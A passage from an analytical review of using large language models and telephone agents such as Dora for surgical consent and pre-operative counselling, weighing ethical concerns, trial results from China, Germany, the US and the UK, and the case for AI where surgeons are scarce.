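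There is substantial evidence against current practice. In a study of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% had obtained consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. Among Irish surgical interns, 73.3% had never been supervised while obtaining consent, and 57% had never had a senior colleague formally explain the procedure. These figures don't measure how often patients misunderstood their operations. They also support the less ambitious remedy of training junior doctors and holding the conversation a week earlier, since much of the app's advantage comes from having weeks instead of minutes to counsel patients.

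The third premise is the most doubtful, as the paper's own demonstration shows. GPT-4 played the app, and Jane told it that the operation sounded invasive and risky but that she didn't want to upset her partner. It replied that the decision should be primarily hers and suggested that she discuss it thoroughly with her partner, and perhaps with a clinician or counsellor. That advice is reasonable if the partner is merely disappointed, but it could make things worse if Jane is afraid of the partner.

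A junior doctor could have asked the patient what would happen if she said no, watched her reaction and fetched the surgeon. GPT-4's reply contained no question about pressure. A better-designed system would include one and alert somebody, but a text-based system would still not detect that a patient was crying while typing "yes". Cameras and microphones might help, though a patient can look calm because someone is watching.

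Allen and colleagues reply that junior doctors don't usually assess voluntariness either, beyond asking whether the patient is willing to proceed. Jane might never have mentioned her partner to a hurried doctor, and if she had, the doctor might not have written it down. The app at least leaves a transcript, but this protects her only if the surgeon reads the relevant line, which becomes less likely as the conversation gets longer. A summary saves time, but if the software failed to flag the remark during the conversation, it may also leave it out of the summary. Allen and colleagues leave open whether the review would save surgeons any time.

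### Sympathy without a sympathiser

An LLM can also be too comforting. In *Large language models for surgical informed consent*, Rudra, Balke and colleagues would allow "passive" empathy, which means recognising signs of fear or uncertainty and alerting staff, but not "active" simulated empathy, which creates an illusion of emotional connection. A separate summary, *Simulated empathy in surgical informed consent* (Rudra, 2025), raises the possibility of false comfort and subtle manipulation.

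Sympathetic wording in software is a design choice. *Evaluating the Presence of Empathic Communication in ChatGPT-Produced Clinical Notes* found that ChatGPT's empathic language depended on the instructions it received. A patient who reads "I understand how worrying this is" may wrongly conclude that a person has noticed the worry and will act on it.

Rudra and colleagues' distinction is hard to maintain in practice. An app that detected fear, sent an alert without telling the patient and went on listing complications would seem callous, and might frighten the patient into ending the conversation. Ordinary courtesy seems acceptable if the patient knows that it comes from software. The app could say that it has told a nurse, if a nurse will respond, but it shouldn't tell a frightened patient that everything will be fine.

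### When influence becomes steering

The wording of a true statement can change a patient's decision. For example, a surgeon can say that 95% of people survive an operation or that 5% die. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, warn that the order and framing of an LLM's questions could likewise suggest how much length of life a patient ought to trade for quality of life, and settle the matter before the patient has thought about it. Commercial interests could also bias the LLM towards more profitable treatments.

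Surgeons steer patients too, often without realising it. A widely used model could steer thousands of people the same way, whereas one surgeon's habit affects only that surgeon's patients. But a hospital can test a model far more thoroughly than it can test a surgeon. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) describes testing LLMs with pairs of questions that mean the same thing but are framed differently, so that any change in the answer comes from the wording. A hospital could test its consent app this way before any patient used it.

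Steering is harder to detect among real patients. If 60% of patients choose surgery after talking to a surgeon and 45% after talking to an LLM, the LLM may have frightened some people away from a useful operation, or the surgeon may have talked some into a needless one.

Allen, Levy and Wilkinson suggest checking whether a patient's decisions match the values the patient expressed beforehand, whether they remain stable on reconsideration, and whether the patient can give reasons for them. The first test has a weakness if the LLM counselling the patient also helped them express those values, because it could influence both the values and the decision so that they match. Someone else would need to record the patient's values first.

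### The scaffolded account of self-determination

Wilkinson and Levy reject the assumption, often behind worries about steering, that a decision is most truly the patient's own when others influence it least. On their "scaffolded" account, people depend on others both for facts and for help in working out what their own values mean in a particular case. A woman may know that she values independence without knowing whether that favours a risky operation now or more help at home later. She may find out by talking to her sister.

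Wilkinson and Levy hold that other people are part of the patient's reasoning, not just a source of useful advice, so cutting her off from them can make the decision less her own. It also follows that a choice can be self-determined even if she would have chosen differently without their influence. Whether it is depends on the nature of the influence and its meaning in her life.

Allen, Levy and Wilkinson extend the account to LLMs. In their scheme, a physician first discusses goals and values with the patient. The patient then uses the LLM at home, with family and friends available, and the LLM produces a report of questions, concerns and possible misunderstandings. The physician reviews the report, discusses any gaps with the patient and confirms consent. The LLM has a larger role than Consent-GPT had because it helps to clarify values as well as explain a procedure already chosen.

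The scaffolded account defeats the objection that any influence from an LLM spoils consent, but it doesn't show that an LLM is a good influence. Wilkinson and Levy require that a patient defer aptly, to people who share her values and respect her enough to listen. The patient knows from experience when to discount her sister's advice. An LLM that adapts to every patient shares no particular patient's values, and its fluent answers give few clues about when it is wrong. The account therefore gives more support to using an LLM to explain, prepare questions and help a patient talk to others than to relying on one as the main adviser.

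### What the British public thought

*Is Consent-GPT valid?* tested how laypeople judge consent obtained by software. The researchers recruited 416 people in the UK in November 2024 and excluded 40, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks. The remaining 376 read about Robin, a patient who needed gallbladder removal, and saw the same consent conversation, written by GPT-4. Each was randomly told that Robin had talked to Consent-GPT, a junior doctor or the treating surgeon. They then rated the consent and whether Robin would be justified in suing the hospital over a known complication.

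| | Consent-GPT | Junior doctor | Treating surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 121 | 131 | 124 |
| Agreed that the consent was valid | 87.6% | 96.2% | 97.6% |
| Strongly agreed | 62.8% | 88.5% | 86.3% |
| Would be satisfied with the process | 59.5% | 93.1% | 96.8% |
| Median support for suing if Robin had been told of the risk (0–100) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Median support for suing if Robin had not been told | 81 | 71 | 75 |

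Most participants thought AI-supported consent was valid, but many would have disliked it. Failing to mention the complication raised support for suing by 61 to 65 points, whether a doctor or the app had held the conversation. Using the app instead of a doctor raised it by only 6 to 10 points. Participants were asked about suing the hospital, so their answers don't show whether they would have blamed the surgeon, the hospital or the app's developer.

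The doctor and the app also differed in time and setting. Robin had ten minutes with a doctor in hospital on the morning of surgery, or access to the app at home for two weeks. The app still came last, though the extra time might have helped its ratings. Participants were aged 19 to 60, with a median of 32, so the survey left out the older people who have many of the operations. Participants also read that the treating surgeon had checked the app's paperwork, so *Is Consent-GPT valid?* doesn't show what people would think of consent that no surgeon had reviewed. Public agreement can't make consent valid if the patient hasn't understood.

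### Three hard cases

A man with a hernia who accepts each explanation, says he has no questions and signs may be well informed and content, or he may be confused, in a hurry or convinced that the computer knows best. An LLM could ask him to describe what would happen if he left the hernia alone. It could also ask, at different points, whether he would put up with some discomfort to avoid an operation and whether he would have an operation to get rid of mild discomfort. If he says yes to both, his agreement carries little information and a clinician should talk to him.

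A patient may want someone else to choose. Wilkinson and Levy accept this as a legitimate way to decide, and a patient can knowingly tell a surgeon to do what the surgeon thinks best. He still needs to understand roughly what he is agreeing to and whose judgement he is adopting. If he believes a surgeon wrote the app's advice about his case when nobody did, he hasn't knowingly deferred to anyone.

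The second patient is a woman whose daughter answers for her. If the daughter is typing, the app may record a fluent, well-informed conversation with her instead of the patient. A language barrier is one innocent reason the daughter might answer, and an app in the mother's language could remove it. Koliou and colleagues still want a clinician to verify translated information and professional interpreters to remain available.

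On the scaffolded account, the daughter's involvement isn't a defect in itself. The mother may have relied on her for every important decision in the past ten years, but she may also be giving in to pressure from her. Wilkinson and Levy suggest that a doctor ask patients whether they feel pressed by family or friends, but the question is useless if the daughter reads it and types the answer. A nurse can talk to the mother alone and then invite the daughter back if the mother wants her there. The app can prepare both of them for that meeting but can't replace it.

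The last patient learns from software that he is not a candidate for surgery. As with the hypothetical robot that refuses patients, consent doesn't protect him, because nobody is asking for his permission. He still needs counselling, starting with an explanation of what "not a candidate" means. The software may have detected no sign of a hernia, estimated that surgery would probably do him more harm than good, or applied a hospital rule that puts other patients first.

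He could respond to each reason differently. He might ask for a physical examination to look for the hernia. If the software weighed harm against benefit, he might accept a higher risk of death than it assumed in return for less pain. If the reason is a shortage of theatre time, he should know that the operation might help him, so that he can look for it elsewhere. Koliou and colleagues say that software shouldn't hide value judgements in its ranking of options and that patients should have a route to care without AI. That route matters more when the refusal is sympathetic, because a man who feels the app has listened to him may be less inclined to ask for a surgeon.

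## Trials and deployments of AI counselling before surgery

Researchers in China, Germany and the United States have let LLMs answer questions from real patients, and several British hospitals routinely use an automated telephone agent. Most of these patients had already agreed to an operation or been referred for one, so the studies test how well software explains surgery much more than how well it helps patients decide whether to have it. The studies also differ in how much the software did alone, and the largest randomised trial was one of the most closely supervised.

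### The Fudan trial in prostate cancer

Radical prostatectomy, the removal of the whole prostate, can cure prostate cancer, but it can leave a man impotent or leaking urine. Urologists at Fudan University Shanghai Cancer Center tested whether an LLM could help prepare men for it. The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload* describes their randomised trial of 268 newly diagnosed men awaiting the operation. Of these, 138 put their questions to an LLM before the usual consultation with a surgeon, and the other 130 had only the consultation. The doctors didn't know which men had used the LLM, though a well-prepared patient could easily have revealed this.

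| | AI-assisted | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 138 | 130 |
| Median anxiety afterwards (GAD-7 questionnaire, 0–21) | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Median workload reported by doctors (NASA-TLX questionnaire, 0–100) | 37 | 54 |
| Average length of the doctor's conversation | 10.8 minutes | 19.4 minutes |

The control group's anxiety score was 6.5 in the results presented at a symposium in February 2026, but 7.5 in Joshua (2026), an oncologist's review of the prostate cancer research at a larger meeting that began in late May. Joshua also gives longer conversations, of 12.6 and 21.9 minutes, but the same group sizes and workload scores. Because several figures changed together, the team may have reanalysed its data, and a simple misprint seems less likely. Until a full paper explains the change, 6.5 is the better figure to quote, since The ASCO Post also gives the range for the middle half of patients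 (4.5 to 8.5). The choice makes little practical difference, because the typical control patient was mildly anxious on either figure (a score of 5 to 9 by the questionnaire's usual cut-offs).

According to the trial's registration, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, researchers verified everything the LLM wrote before passing it on to the men, so the trial tested supervised counselling. Neither conference report records how often the researchers had to correct an answer, which anyone who wanted to remove the check would need to know.

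Doctors in the AI group talked for 8.6 minutes less per patient, but that figure leaves out the time researchers spent checking the system's answers. The men asked about 13 questions each, so if checking an answer took more than about 40 seconds, the hospital spent more staff time than it saved. It might still benefit if nurses did the checking, because that would free surgeons' time. The Fudan team plans to have the system send unsuitable questions to doctors, so that staff need to review fewer answers.

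The ASCO Post also mentions an exploratory analysis in which the LLM improved anxiety and mood without a doctor's consultation. This analysis probably compared the AI group's scores before the LLM session with their scores 24 hours after it, as planned in MedPath's *AI-LLM Communication Aid in Prostate Cancer Care (AI-CAP)*, another copy of the registration. Such a comparison has no control group, and a human had still approved every answer. The men also knew that they would see a surgeon, which may itself have reassured them.

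The main result warrants caution for other reasons too. The AI group got an extra conversation and the control group got nothing in its place, so a nurse or a good leaflet might have calmed the men just as well. The standard GAD-7 asks about the previous two weeks, so it is poorly suited to measuring a change within a day. The team randomised by room, not by individual. Men who share a room may influence one another's mood, and an analysis that ignores this makes the result look more certain than it is. The team registered the trial in June 2025, four months after its stated start, with a target of 160 patients. Enlarging a trial does no harm if researchers decide to do it before seeing the results, but the conference reports don't explain when or why this team did. The difference in anxiety is large enough that it would probably survive these problems, but it is less clear whether the LLM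 or simply the extra attention caused it.

### Trials with lighter supervision

In a smaller Chinese trial, LLMs answered patients directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of preoperative education by artificial intelligence versus traditional physicians*, randomised 75 patients hospitalised in Dongguan for surgery to remove urinary stones. A urologist first gave everyone a standard consultation 12 hours before the operation. Each patient then had a half-hour question-and-answer session with GPT-4o (in ChatGPT), Baidu's Ernie Bot or a urologist. Senior urologists reviewed the recorded conversations only later, so nobody could stop a wrong answer from reaching a patient.

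| Median per patient, except errors | ChatGPT | Ernie Bot | Urologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before the session | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Anxiety just after it | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Anxiety 3 hours before surgery | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| Anxiety 3 hours after surgery | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Questions asked | 23 | 10 | 11 |
| Errors found, whole group | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues measured anxiety with a short questionnaire and treated scores above 9.5 as high. The urologists calmed patients most, and ChatGPT came fairly close. ChatGPT's patients asked about twice as many questions as the urologists' patients, perhaps because people feel less embarrassed about taking up a machine's time. Ernie Bot gave safe but guarded answers, and patients were much less satisfied with it. The two LLMs produced quite different results in the same job, so a trial of one product is weak evidence about another.

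The Dongguan study is a fairer comparison than the Fudan study because all three groups got extra time. But each group had only 25 patients, too few to measure the differences precisely. All the patients were otherwise healthy, and the researchers excluded anyone who refused to use AI. The counselling also took place the night before surgery, which is a poor time to make a real decision. One patient asked whether the surgery was really necessary, but it would have been hard to act on the answer by then.

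Three of roughly 575 answers were wrong, which is a low rate per answer. But if each error went to a different person, about one in eight patients who used ChatGPT received a wrong answer.

A German study of the same model, *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (2025), found far more errors. It included 36 patients awaiting hip replacement at the Charité hospital in Berlin. A doctor explained the operation to each patient, then answered the first 12 patients' questions as usual. For the next 12, the doctor typed each question into ChatGPT and read the reply aloud word for word. For the last 12, ChatGPT also had a document about the operation and the hospital's procedures, with instructions to answer only from it. Giving a model reference text in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

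Doctors judged 15 of ChatGPT's 39 answers (38%) to be at least partly made up or wrong. When ChatGPT was given the hospital's document, the number was 5 of 52 (10%). The doctor in the room corrected each mistake before the session ended, so these patients were better protected than those in Dongguan. Differences in how strictly reviewers counted mistakes probably explain much of the gap between 38% in Berlin and under 1% in Dongguan. The Berlin team checked answers against the hospital's own procedures, which ChatGPT had no access to without the document. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models make fewer factual mistakes, but any model still needs to be given a particular hospital's rules, such as when patients should start walking again.

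Patients who had ChatGPT with the document felt better informed than those who had ChatGPT alone. But most patients in all three groups said they would prefer less accurate information from a human to more accurate information from an AI system with no human present. The Berlin team assigned patients to groups in order of arrival rather than at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

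Mayo Clinic in the United States has gone further in tailoring answers to the individual with MedEduChat, an LLM agent connected to the patient's electronic health record. The agent can take account of the cancer's stage, test results, medicines and past treatment, according to UroToday's *Personalizing Prostate Cancer Education for Patients Using an EHR-Integrated LLM Agent*. Fifteen men whose prostate cancer had not spread and three clinicians tried it between May 2024 and April 2025, according to *Personalizing prostate cancer education for patients using an EHR-Integrated LLM agent*. The patients' confidence in managing their health rose from 9.9 to 13.9 on a 16-point scale. Reviewers scored 85 exchanges out of 3, giving averages of 2.9 for accuracy and 2.7 for both completeness and safety, Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Mayo launches EHR-based AI cancer tool*.

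The Mayo study had no control group, and its 15 participants were likely to favour the tool because they had volunteered to try it. The average safety score of 2.7 could mean that nearly every answer was slightly imperfect or that a few were dangerous, and a hospital needs to know which. Mayo Clinic nevertheless plans to use MedEduChat at its campuses in Arizona, Florida and Minnesota, and to extend it to other cancers.

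### Dora before cataract surgery

Many more patients have spoken to Dora, made by the Oxford company Ufonia, than to any of these chatbots. Dora telephones people with a cataract, a clouding of the eye's lens that surgeons treat by replacing the lens. Patients need no app or internet connection.

In *Using An Artificial Intelligence Telephone Call To Automate Cataract Pre-Assessment Appointments*, Higham, Lim and colleagues (2024) evaluated calls that Dora made for a large teaching hospital in Oxford between March 2023 and March 2024. Everyone referred for routine cataract surgery was due a call before their first clinic visit, and 1,504 people, with an average age of 76, completed one. The calls covered 18 topics, including medicines and whether the patient could lie flat, which matters because patients are usually awake during surgery and must keep still. They also included what the team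 calls a shared decision-making discussion. Six of the 11 authors worked for Ufonia.

An expert who listened to the calls agreed with Dora's record of the answers 93% of the time, across 20,950 questions. If those questions came from all 1,504 calls, that is about 14 a call, and 7% disagreement means roughly one disputed answer per patient. In a three-week comparison of 654 items, Dora's records agreed with what clinicians found face to face 86% of the time. Only this second check could reveal that a patient had forgotten to mention a medicine, because the expert heard only what was said on the call. A nurse on the telephone would miss the forgotten medicine too, so a fair test would compare Dora with a nurse making the same calls, which Higham and colleagues didn't report.

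In Oxford, Dora fills in a checklist that goes into the patient's record and shortens the nurse's assessment at the hospital, according to Oxford University Hospitals' *AI assistant shows great promise in cataract care pathway* (2024). Higham and colleagues put the saving at 12 minutes per consultation. Patients can also ask Dora questions. Ufonia may summarise patients' own answers back to them before passing them to the hospital, according to Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust's *FAQs Dora the digital assistant for cataract patients*. Staff still examine patients, decide whether to recommend surgery and obtain consent.

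The most influential question on Dora's checklist is whether the patient wants the operation. In the Oxford evaluation, 5.4% of patients, or about 81 people, were unsure or said no. Higham and colleagues count this as a benefit because the hospital avoided unnecessary appointments. That is reasonable for patients who have firmly decided against surgery, but those who are unsure may need the appointment more than patients who have already made up their minds. The evaluation doesn't separate the two groups or report what happened to them.

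Hospitals have an incentive to accept a "no" without checking it. DigitalHealth.London's *Implementing Automated AI-driven Dora Phone Calls to Patients* quotes a manager at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London, who says that when patients tell Dora they don't want surgery, the clinic can give their appointments to other people. This helps to shorten the waiting list, but a patient could lose their place because of a hasty or misrecorded answer, so a person should ring back before cancelling anything. Two-minute calls to 81 patients would take less than three hours in a year.

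In Hampshire, Dora takes a medical history and can offer patients a choice of hospital based on distance and waiting time. Healthcare Management's *Hampshire trust cuts waiting list for cataract surgeries with AI* reports that the average wait for simple cataract operations fell from 35 weeks to 10 or less, but the evidence is too weak to attribute the fall to Dora, as the article does. Dora had made only about 1,200 calls since January 2024, and the local clinical lead also credits the hospitals' own efforts and a new single entry point for referrals. Sending patients to the hospital with the shortest queue could also reduce waits if staff made the calls. In a survey covering the second half of 2024, 92% of patients were extremely satisfied.

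BBC News' *AI assistant eases NHS pressure in cataract care* reported in 2024 that nine hospital trusts, mostly in southern England, were using Dora.

### What Dora gets wrong

The more detailed evaluations of Dora cover its calls after surgery to check for complications, but they also show how the software handles an elderly patient's answers. The follow-up version sorts each answer into one of a fixed set of categories, such as "red eye", and rules determine the next question, so it doesn't write its own replies as an LLM does. If its confidence in the category is low, it asks the patient to repeat or rephrase the answer, up to twice. When information is still missing, or the patient asks something Dora can't answer, it flags the call for a clinician.

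In *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (2025), Wanten, Bauer and colleagues tested a Dutch version of Dora on 105 patients in Maastricht. Three of the seven authors worked for Ufonia. A week after surgery, Dora had a sensitivity of 100% compared with clinicians who telephoned the same patients, but the clinicians had found a problem in only one of the 87 patients compared. Dora flagged that patient and 50 others, so a hospital using it would still have to review more than half of its patients.

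Dora's telephone calls four weeks after surgery missed four people whose care changed after a clinic visit. Three had complications without symptoms that a doctor could see only through a microscope, so no telephone call, by a human or a machine, could have found them. The fourth had a complaint about the other eye.

Two smaller mistakes are more relevant to counselling. Two patients told Dora that they had new floaters, specks drifting across their vision that can be a warning of retinal damage. The software didn't register their answers, so it followed its script and asked again. Both patients then said they had no floaters, and Dora recorded that. Perhaps they thought the repeated question meant their first answer was wrong. The same could happen when Dora asks whether someone wants an operation. A clinician who read only the summary would not know that the patient had changed their answer.

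### Omissions, language and literacy

An accurate explanation can still leave out information a patient needs to decide. Liu et al. (2025), a different team from the one that studied pancreatic cancer, had GPT-4-Turbo, Claude-3-Opus and Gemini-1.5-Pro write material for patients considering an operation for a badly torn shoulder tendon. All three produced readable text, but it left out other treatments and the risks of not having the operation. Checking the text against an approved list of topics would reveal these omissions, but counting errors wouldn't, since every sentence could be true.

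Balas, Bowling and Shakhnazaryan (2026), in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence communication platform for racial biases*, found that a related tool for men considering genetic testing for prostate cancer gave inaccurate information in 32% of its answers. Most of the errors concerned cost, insurance and how to give a sample. Like ChatGPT in Berlin, the tool had trouble with practical details that vary from place to place. Its accuracy didn't differ by the patient's race, but its answers were hard to read, at a US tenth- to thirteenth-grade level depending on the readability formula. Alshak, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing ChatGPT*, cite a recommended level of sixth grade or below, stricter than the eighth-grade standard mentioned earlier.

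Few of these studies included the people most likely to have trouble with AI counselling. The Fudan trial required men to complete questionnaires alone. The Dongguan trial excluded patients with severe language barriers, and the Berlin study took only those who could read German. In Maastricht, Wanten and colleagues excluded people who didn't speak Dutch and those with serious hearing or memory problems. These exclusions make sense for a first test of a new system, but they leave almost no evidence about patients who can't read, speak a minority language or need a relative's help. Such patients are common in many of the places with the fewest surgeons.

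A telephone agent could help people who can't read, provided it speaks their language. In the Dutch version of Dora, software translated each patient's answer into English, chose a reply and translated it into Dutch. This was fairly safe because Dora could give only a limited number of replies, and a bilingual clinician had already checked them all. Patients could say anything, so the researchers went through Dutch phrases that the software hadn't recognised, assigned each to a category by hand and added them to its training data. They also tested regional accents with volunteers. Someone would have to repeat that work for every new language, which would be slow in a country with dozens of them.

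Ufonia's next version will use an LLM instead. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (2026), a focus-group study in the United Kingdom, describes plans for a trial in which an LLM will hold the conversation in several languages. Fixed rules will still decide whether a call counts as a "pass" or a "fail", and clinicians will review the results. An LLM should cope better with unexpected answers, but its possible sentences can't all be checked beforehand, as the Dutch team's were. The trial will also concern follow-up after surgery, and asking in Turkish whether an eye is red is easier than explaining a choice between operations.

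### Anxiety, satisfaction and understanding

Most of these studies measured how patients felt. None of the measures in the last column below tested whether patients could correctly describe the operation and its alternatives afterwards.

| Study | What the AI did | Who checked it | Closest measure to understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan (The ASCO Post) | Answered questions before the surgeon's consultation | Researchers, before patients saw the answers | Patients' own view of how well they understood their illness |
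| Zhang and colleagues | Answered questions for half an hour | Senior urologists, afterwards | A rating of understanding out of 10 |
| Berlin (*Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*) | Answered questions that a doctor typed in | The doctor in the room | How well informed patients felt |
| MedEduChat (Becker's Hospital Review) | Answered questions using the patient's record | Reviewers, who rated 85 exchanges | Confidence in managing one's health |
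| Dora (Higham and colleagues) | Took a history and asked whether the patient wanted surgery | An expert listener, and clinicians at the visit | The share of patients who were unsure or didn't want surgery |

The Berlin team came closest to testing what patients learned. It gave them nine multiple-choice questions about hip replacement, but only before the consultation, to check that they could follow it. Repeating the questions afterwards would have taken a few minutes and shown whether ChatGPT had taught the patients anything.

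Patients who feel well informed may still misunderstand their treatment. In *OncoEducate*, Litt, Wodzinski and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people with urological cancers an AI-written, clinician-reviewed handout about their drug treatment. The treatment was not surgery, but the finding is relevant to surgical counselling. The patients' median rating was 7 out of 7 both for how informative the handout was and for how easy it was to read. Yet only 65% correctly identified their treatment as palliative, meaning that it could control the cancer but not cure it. The rest were mistaken about its purpose or unaware of it. There was no control group, so the handout may still have improved patients' understanding.

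Lower anxiety is a similarly weak sign of good counselling. A doctor who told every man that prostatectomy was almost harmless would probably lower his anxiety, shorten the conversation and earn a high satisfaction score. The Fudan researchers checked the answers, so such false comfort is unlikely in their trial, but their results alone couldn't have revealed it. Good counselling could also make a man more anxious but better prepared to choose, if he learns for the first time that he may become incontinent and that radiotherapy might suit him better.

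In the Fudan registration, patients fill in their last questionnaires 24 hours after the consultation, which is too early to measure regret because they can't yet know whether they will be incontinent. Researchers studying regret would have to ask them again a year or so later. To test whether the choice matched the patient's values, they would also need to enrol men who hadn't yet chosen between surgery, radiotherapy and watchful monitoring, whereas all 268 men in Shanghai were already due to have surgery.

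Larger trials are under way, though most use the same measures as earlier ones. One that began in Guangxi, China, in May 2026 aims to enrol 1,080 urology patients and compare AI with specialists in educating patients before surgery. It will measure anxiety and satisfaction, and the team then plans to extend it to 11 more hospitals in China and abroad, according to Syfrah. Tundra Space's *AI-Assisted Patient Support in mHSPC* describes the Fudan team's next trial, which will give men with metastatic prostate cancer an AI agent on their phones and measure anxiety, satisfaction and sleep.

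Veeva's *RCT of NLP based feedback for improving SDM* describes a trial at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles with 24 doctors and 259 men with early prostate cancer. Software analyses how the doctor explained the main trade-offs between treatments and gives feedback on the quality of the explanation. The trial is meant to improve the patients' decisions as well as the doctors' explanations. The patient still talks only to a doctor, so the AI can improve counselling only where there is a doctor to provide it.

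## The argument from scarcity and its premises

Most of the AI systems described so far have worked alongside surgeons. People who promote them often have other places in mind, where a patient may never meet a surgeon and software could be useful without matching one. Their argument has four premises:

1. Many patients will not see a surgeon in time.
2. For them, selection or counselling by AI is better than what they would otherwise get.
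3. Using AI for these tasks does not displace a better remedy.
4. Patients whom the AI selects can then have the operation.

If all four are true, a health service may delegate selection or counselling to AI for these patients, even if a surgeon would do it better.

This argument allows for surgeons outperforming an LLM, so a study with that result doesn't refute it. A more serious problem is that all four premises have to be true of the same patients, but the evidence for them usually comes from different places. A shortage of surgeons in Mozambique, an accurate LLM in California and an available operating theatre in London don't together justify using AI in any of the three.

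### Who will not see a surgeon in time

The shortage described earlier makes the first premise true for much of rural Africa, but what counts as "in time" depends on the disease. A woman in obstructed labour can wait only hours, while a man with a mild hernia can often wait months for a visiting surgical team, so he may see a surgeon even if none lives in his district.

Visiting teams still have to choose their patients. In 2017 and 2018, three surgical camps at a rural hospital in Sierra Leone offered free hernia repairs. *Outcomes after elective inguinal hernia repair with mesh performed by associate clinicians* (Ashley, Ashley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team screened 918 patients and found that 531 did not meet the criteria. Some of the 531 may have needed surgery, because the camps were part of a research project that accepted only fairly healthy men with a first hernia. Screening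 on this scale takes time that a small team could spend operating. Software could do some of it in advance, but someone would still have to physically examine each patient.

### Better than what?

Whether AI is an improvement depends on what patients would get without it. That could be no assessment at all, or an assessment by a trained health worker who isn't a surgeon or by a surgeon working remotely.

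A man whom nobody assesses keeps his hernia, so even mediocre software could help him, but its mistakes can also harm patients. Ashley and colleagues estimated that 9.6% of men have an inguinal hernia. Suppose software questions 1,000 men by telephone and correctly classifies 90% of those with a hernia and 90% of those without. It would send 86 men with a hernia to hospital, along with 90 who don't have one. The Sierra Leone team refunded patients $6.50 for each journey, a substantial sum in one of the world's poorest countries. Finding 86 hernias justifies the wasted journeys, provided that a clinician at the hospital examines everyone before operating. With a disease that the hospital can't check for, a false alarm could lead to a needless operation.

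Software may also be less accurate in use than in tests. Kathryn Chu, who directs the Center for Global Surgery at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, described a phone app for detecting infected surgical wounds that worked in the UK but failed in Africa. Its developers had used data from emergency abdominal operations and light-skinned patients, allAfrica reports.

The argument that AI is better than nothing is stronger for counselling. A patient who knows nothing about hernias gains from an accurate explanation in her own language. Chu also asks whether patients have meaningful choices or have to accept whatever they are offered. An LLM can describe open repair, keyhole repair and watchful waiting, but if the hospital offers only open repair, the explanation has to make that clear.

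In many districts the realistic alternative is an associate clinician, a health worker with training between a nurse's and a doctor's. Researchers know much more about how well these clinicians operate than about how well they select patients. The closest evidence concerns caesareans. In *A cross‐sectional study of caesarean deliveries performed by medical doctors*, Westendorp, Jalloh and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 5,748 women who gave birth at nine government hospitals in Sierra Leone. Associate clinicians performed 46.5% of the caesareans and doctors 49.1%.

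The study suggests that some women were having caesareans they didn't need, while others who needed one went without. Women seldom need a caesarean if they have given birth before without one and go into labour naturally at term, with a single baby lying head down. Yet 22.4% of such women in the study had one, compared with 13.9% in a study from Tanzania and 1.6% in one from Pakistan. Some had probably reached hospital late and with complications, although Westendorp and colleagues think stricter criteria would prevent some needless operations. Only 4.4% of all births in the country were by caesarean, well below the 10% at which outcomes for mothers and babies improve. An AI adviser on the labour ward might prevent some needless caesareans, but it couldn't help women who never get to a hospital.

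The registers recorded who operated but not who made the decision, and Westendorp and colleagues describe decision-making as "largely unexplored". The quality of the human judgement that AI would have to improve on is therefore unknown. An AI model trained on these hospitals' records might also learn to recommend needless caesareans like those in the records. A trial comparing clinicians with and without the software, as described earlier, could show whether it helps.

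A surgeon on the telephone is the hardest alternative for AI to beat. The surgeon can question the patient, look at photographs and tell a nurse where to press. Several of the comparisons described earlier counted a specialist's reading of the records as the right answer, so in those tests software could at best match a remote specialist. Its advantage would be availability at night or when every surgeon is operating. Allyn Ausländer of Operation Smile, a charity that provides cleft surgery, told the conference where Chu spoke that telemedicine was one of the simplest ways for AI to widen access to care. But a video call with a surgeon doesn't need AI, and a hospital that can arrange one shouldn't justify its software by comparing it with no assessment.

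### Task-sharing, telesurgery and robots

AI could be better than nothing and still be the wrong choice if it took money, trainers or political attention from something more useful. The main alternative is task-sharing, which has a good record in the operating theatre.

*Outcomes After Elective Inguinal Hernia Repair Performed by Associate Clinicians* (Ashley, Ashley and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in which 230 men at the Sierra Leonean camps were randomly assigned to have an associate clinician or a doctor repair their hernia with mesh. The associate clinicians had a three-year diploma in community health, at least two years' experience and three years of surgical training. The doctors had completed medical school and an internship but were not surgeons. Both the associate clinicians and the doctors took a course in mesh repair, with one day of theory and one to three days of supervised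 operations.

A year later, the hernia had come back in 1 of 109 men treated by associate clinicians (0.9%) and 7 of 102 treated by doctors (6.9%). After five years the figures were 1.7% and 7.0%, a difference that could just about be due to chance. The associate clinicians therefore did at least as well as the doctors who would otherwise have operated, but the trial didn't compare them with surgeons. It also didn't test how well they selected patients, because the research team had chosen men without serious illness whose hernias could be pushed back in.

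The evidence on caesareans is weaker because the studies were not randomised. In *A comparison of clinical officers with medical doctors*, Wilson, Lissauer and colleagues pooled six studies of 16,018 women. They found no significant difference in deaths of mothers or babies between operations by doctors and those by clinical officers, as some African countries call these staff. But a mother's odds of death with a clinical officer could have been anywhere from 22% lower to 2.75 times as high as with a doctor. Wound infections and reopened wounds were more common after clinical officers' operations.

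van Duinen, Kamara and colleagues, in *Caesarean section performed by medical doctors and associate clinicians in Sierra Leone*, later recorded one maternal death after 443 operations by associate clinicians and 15 after 831 by doctors. The doctors did more of the work outside office hours and may have had the sicker patients, so this gap probably exaggerates the associate clinicians' skill. Their patients were also about twice as likely to return to hospital.

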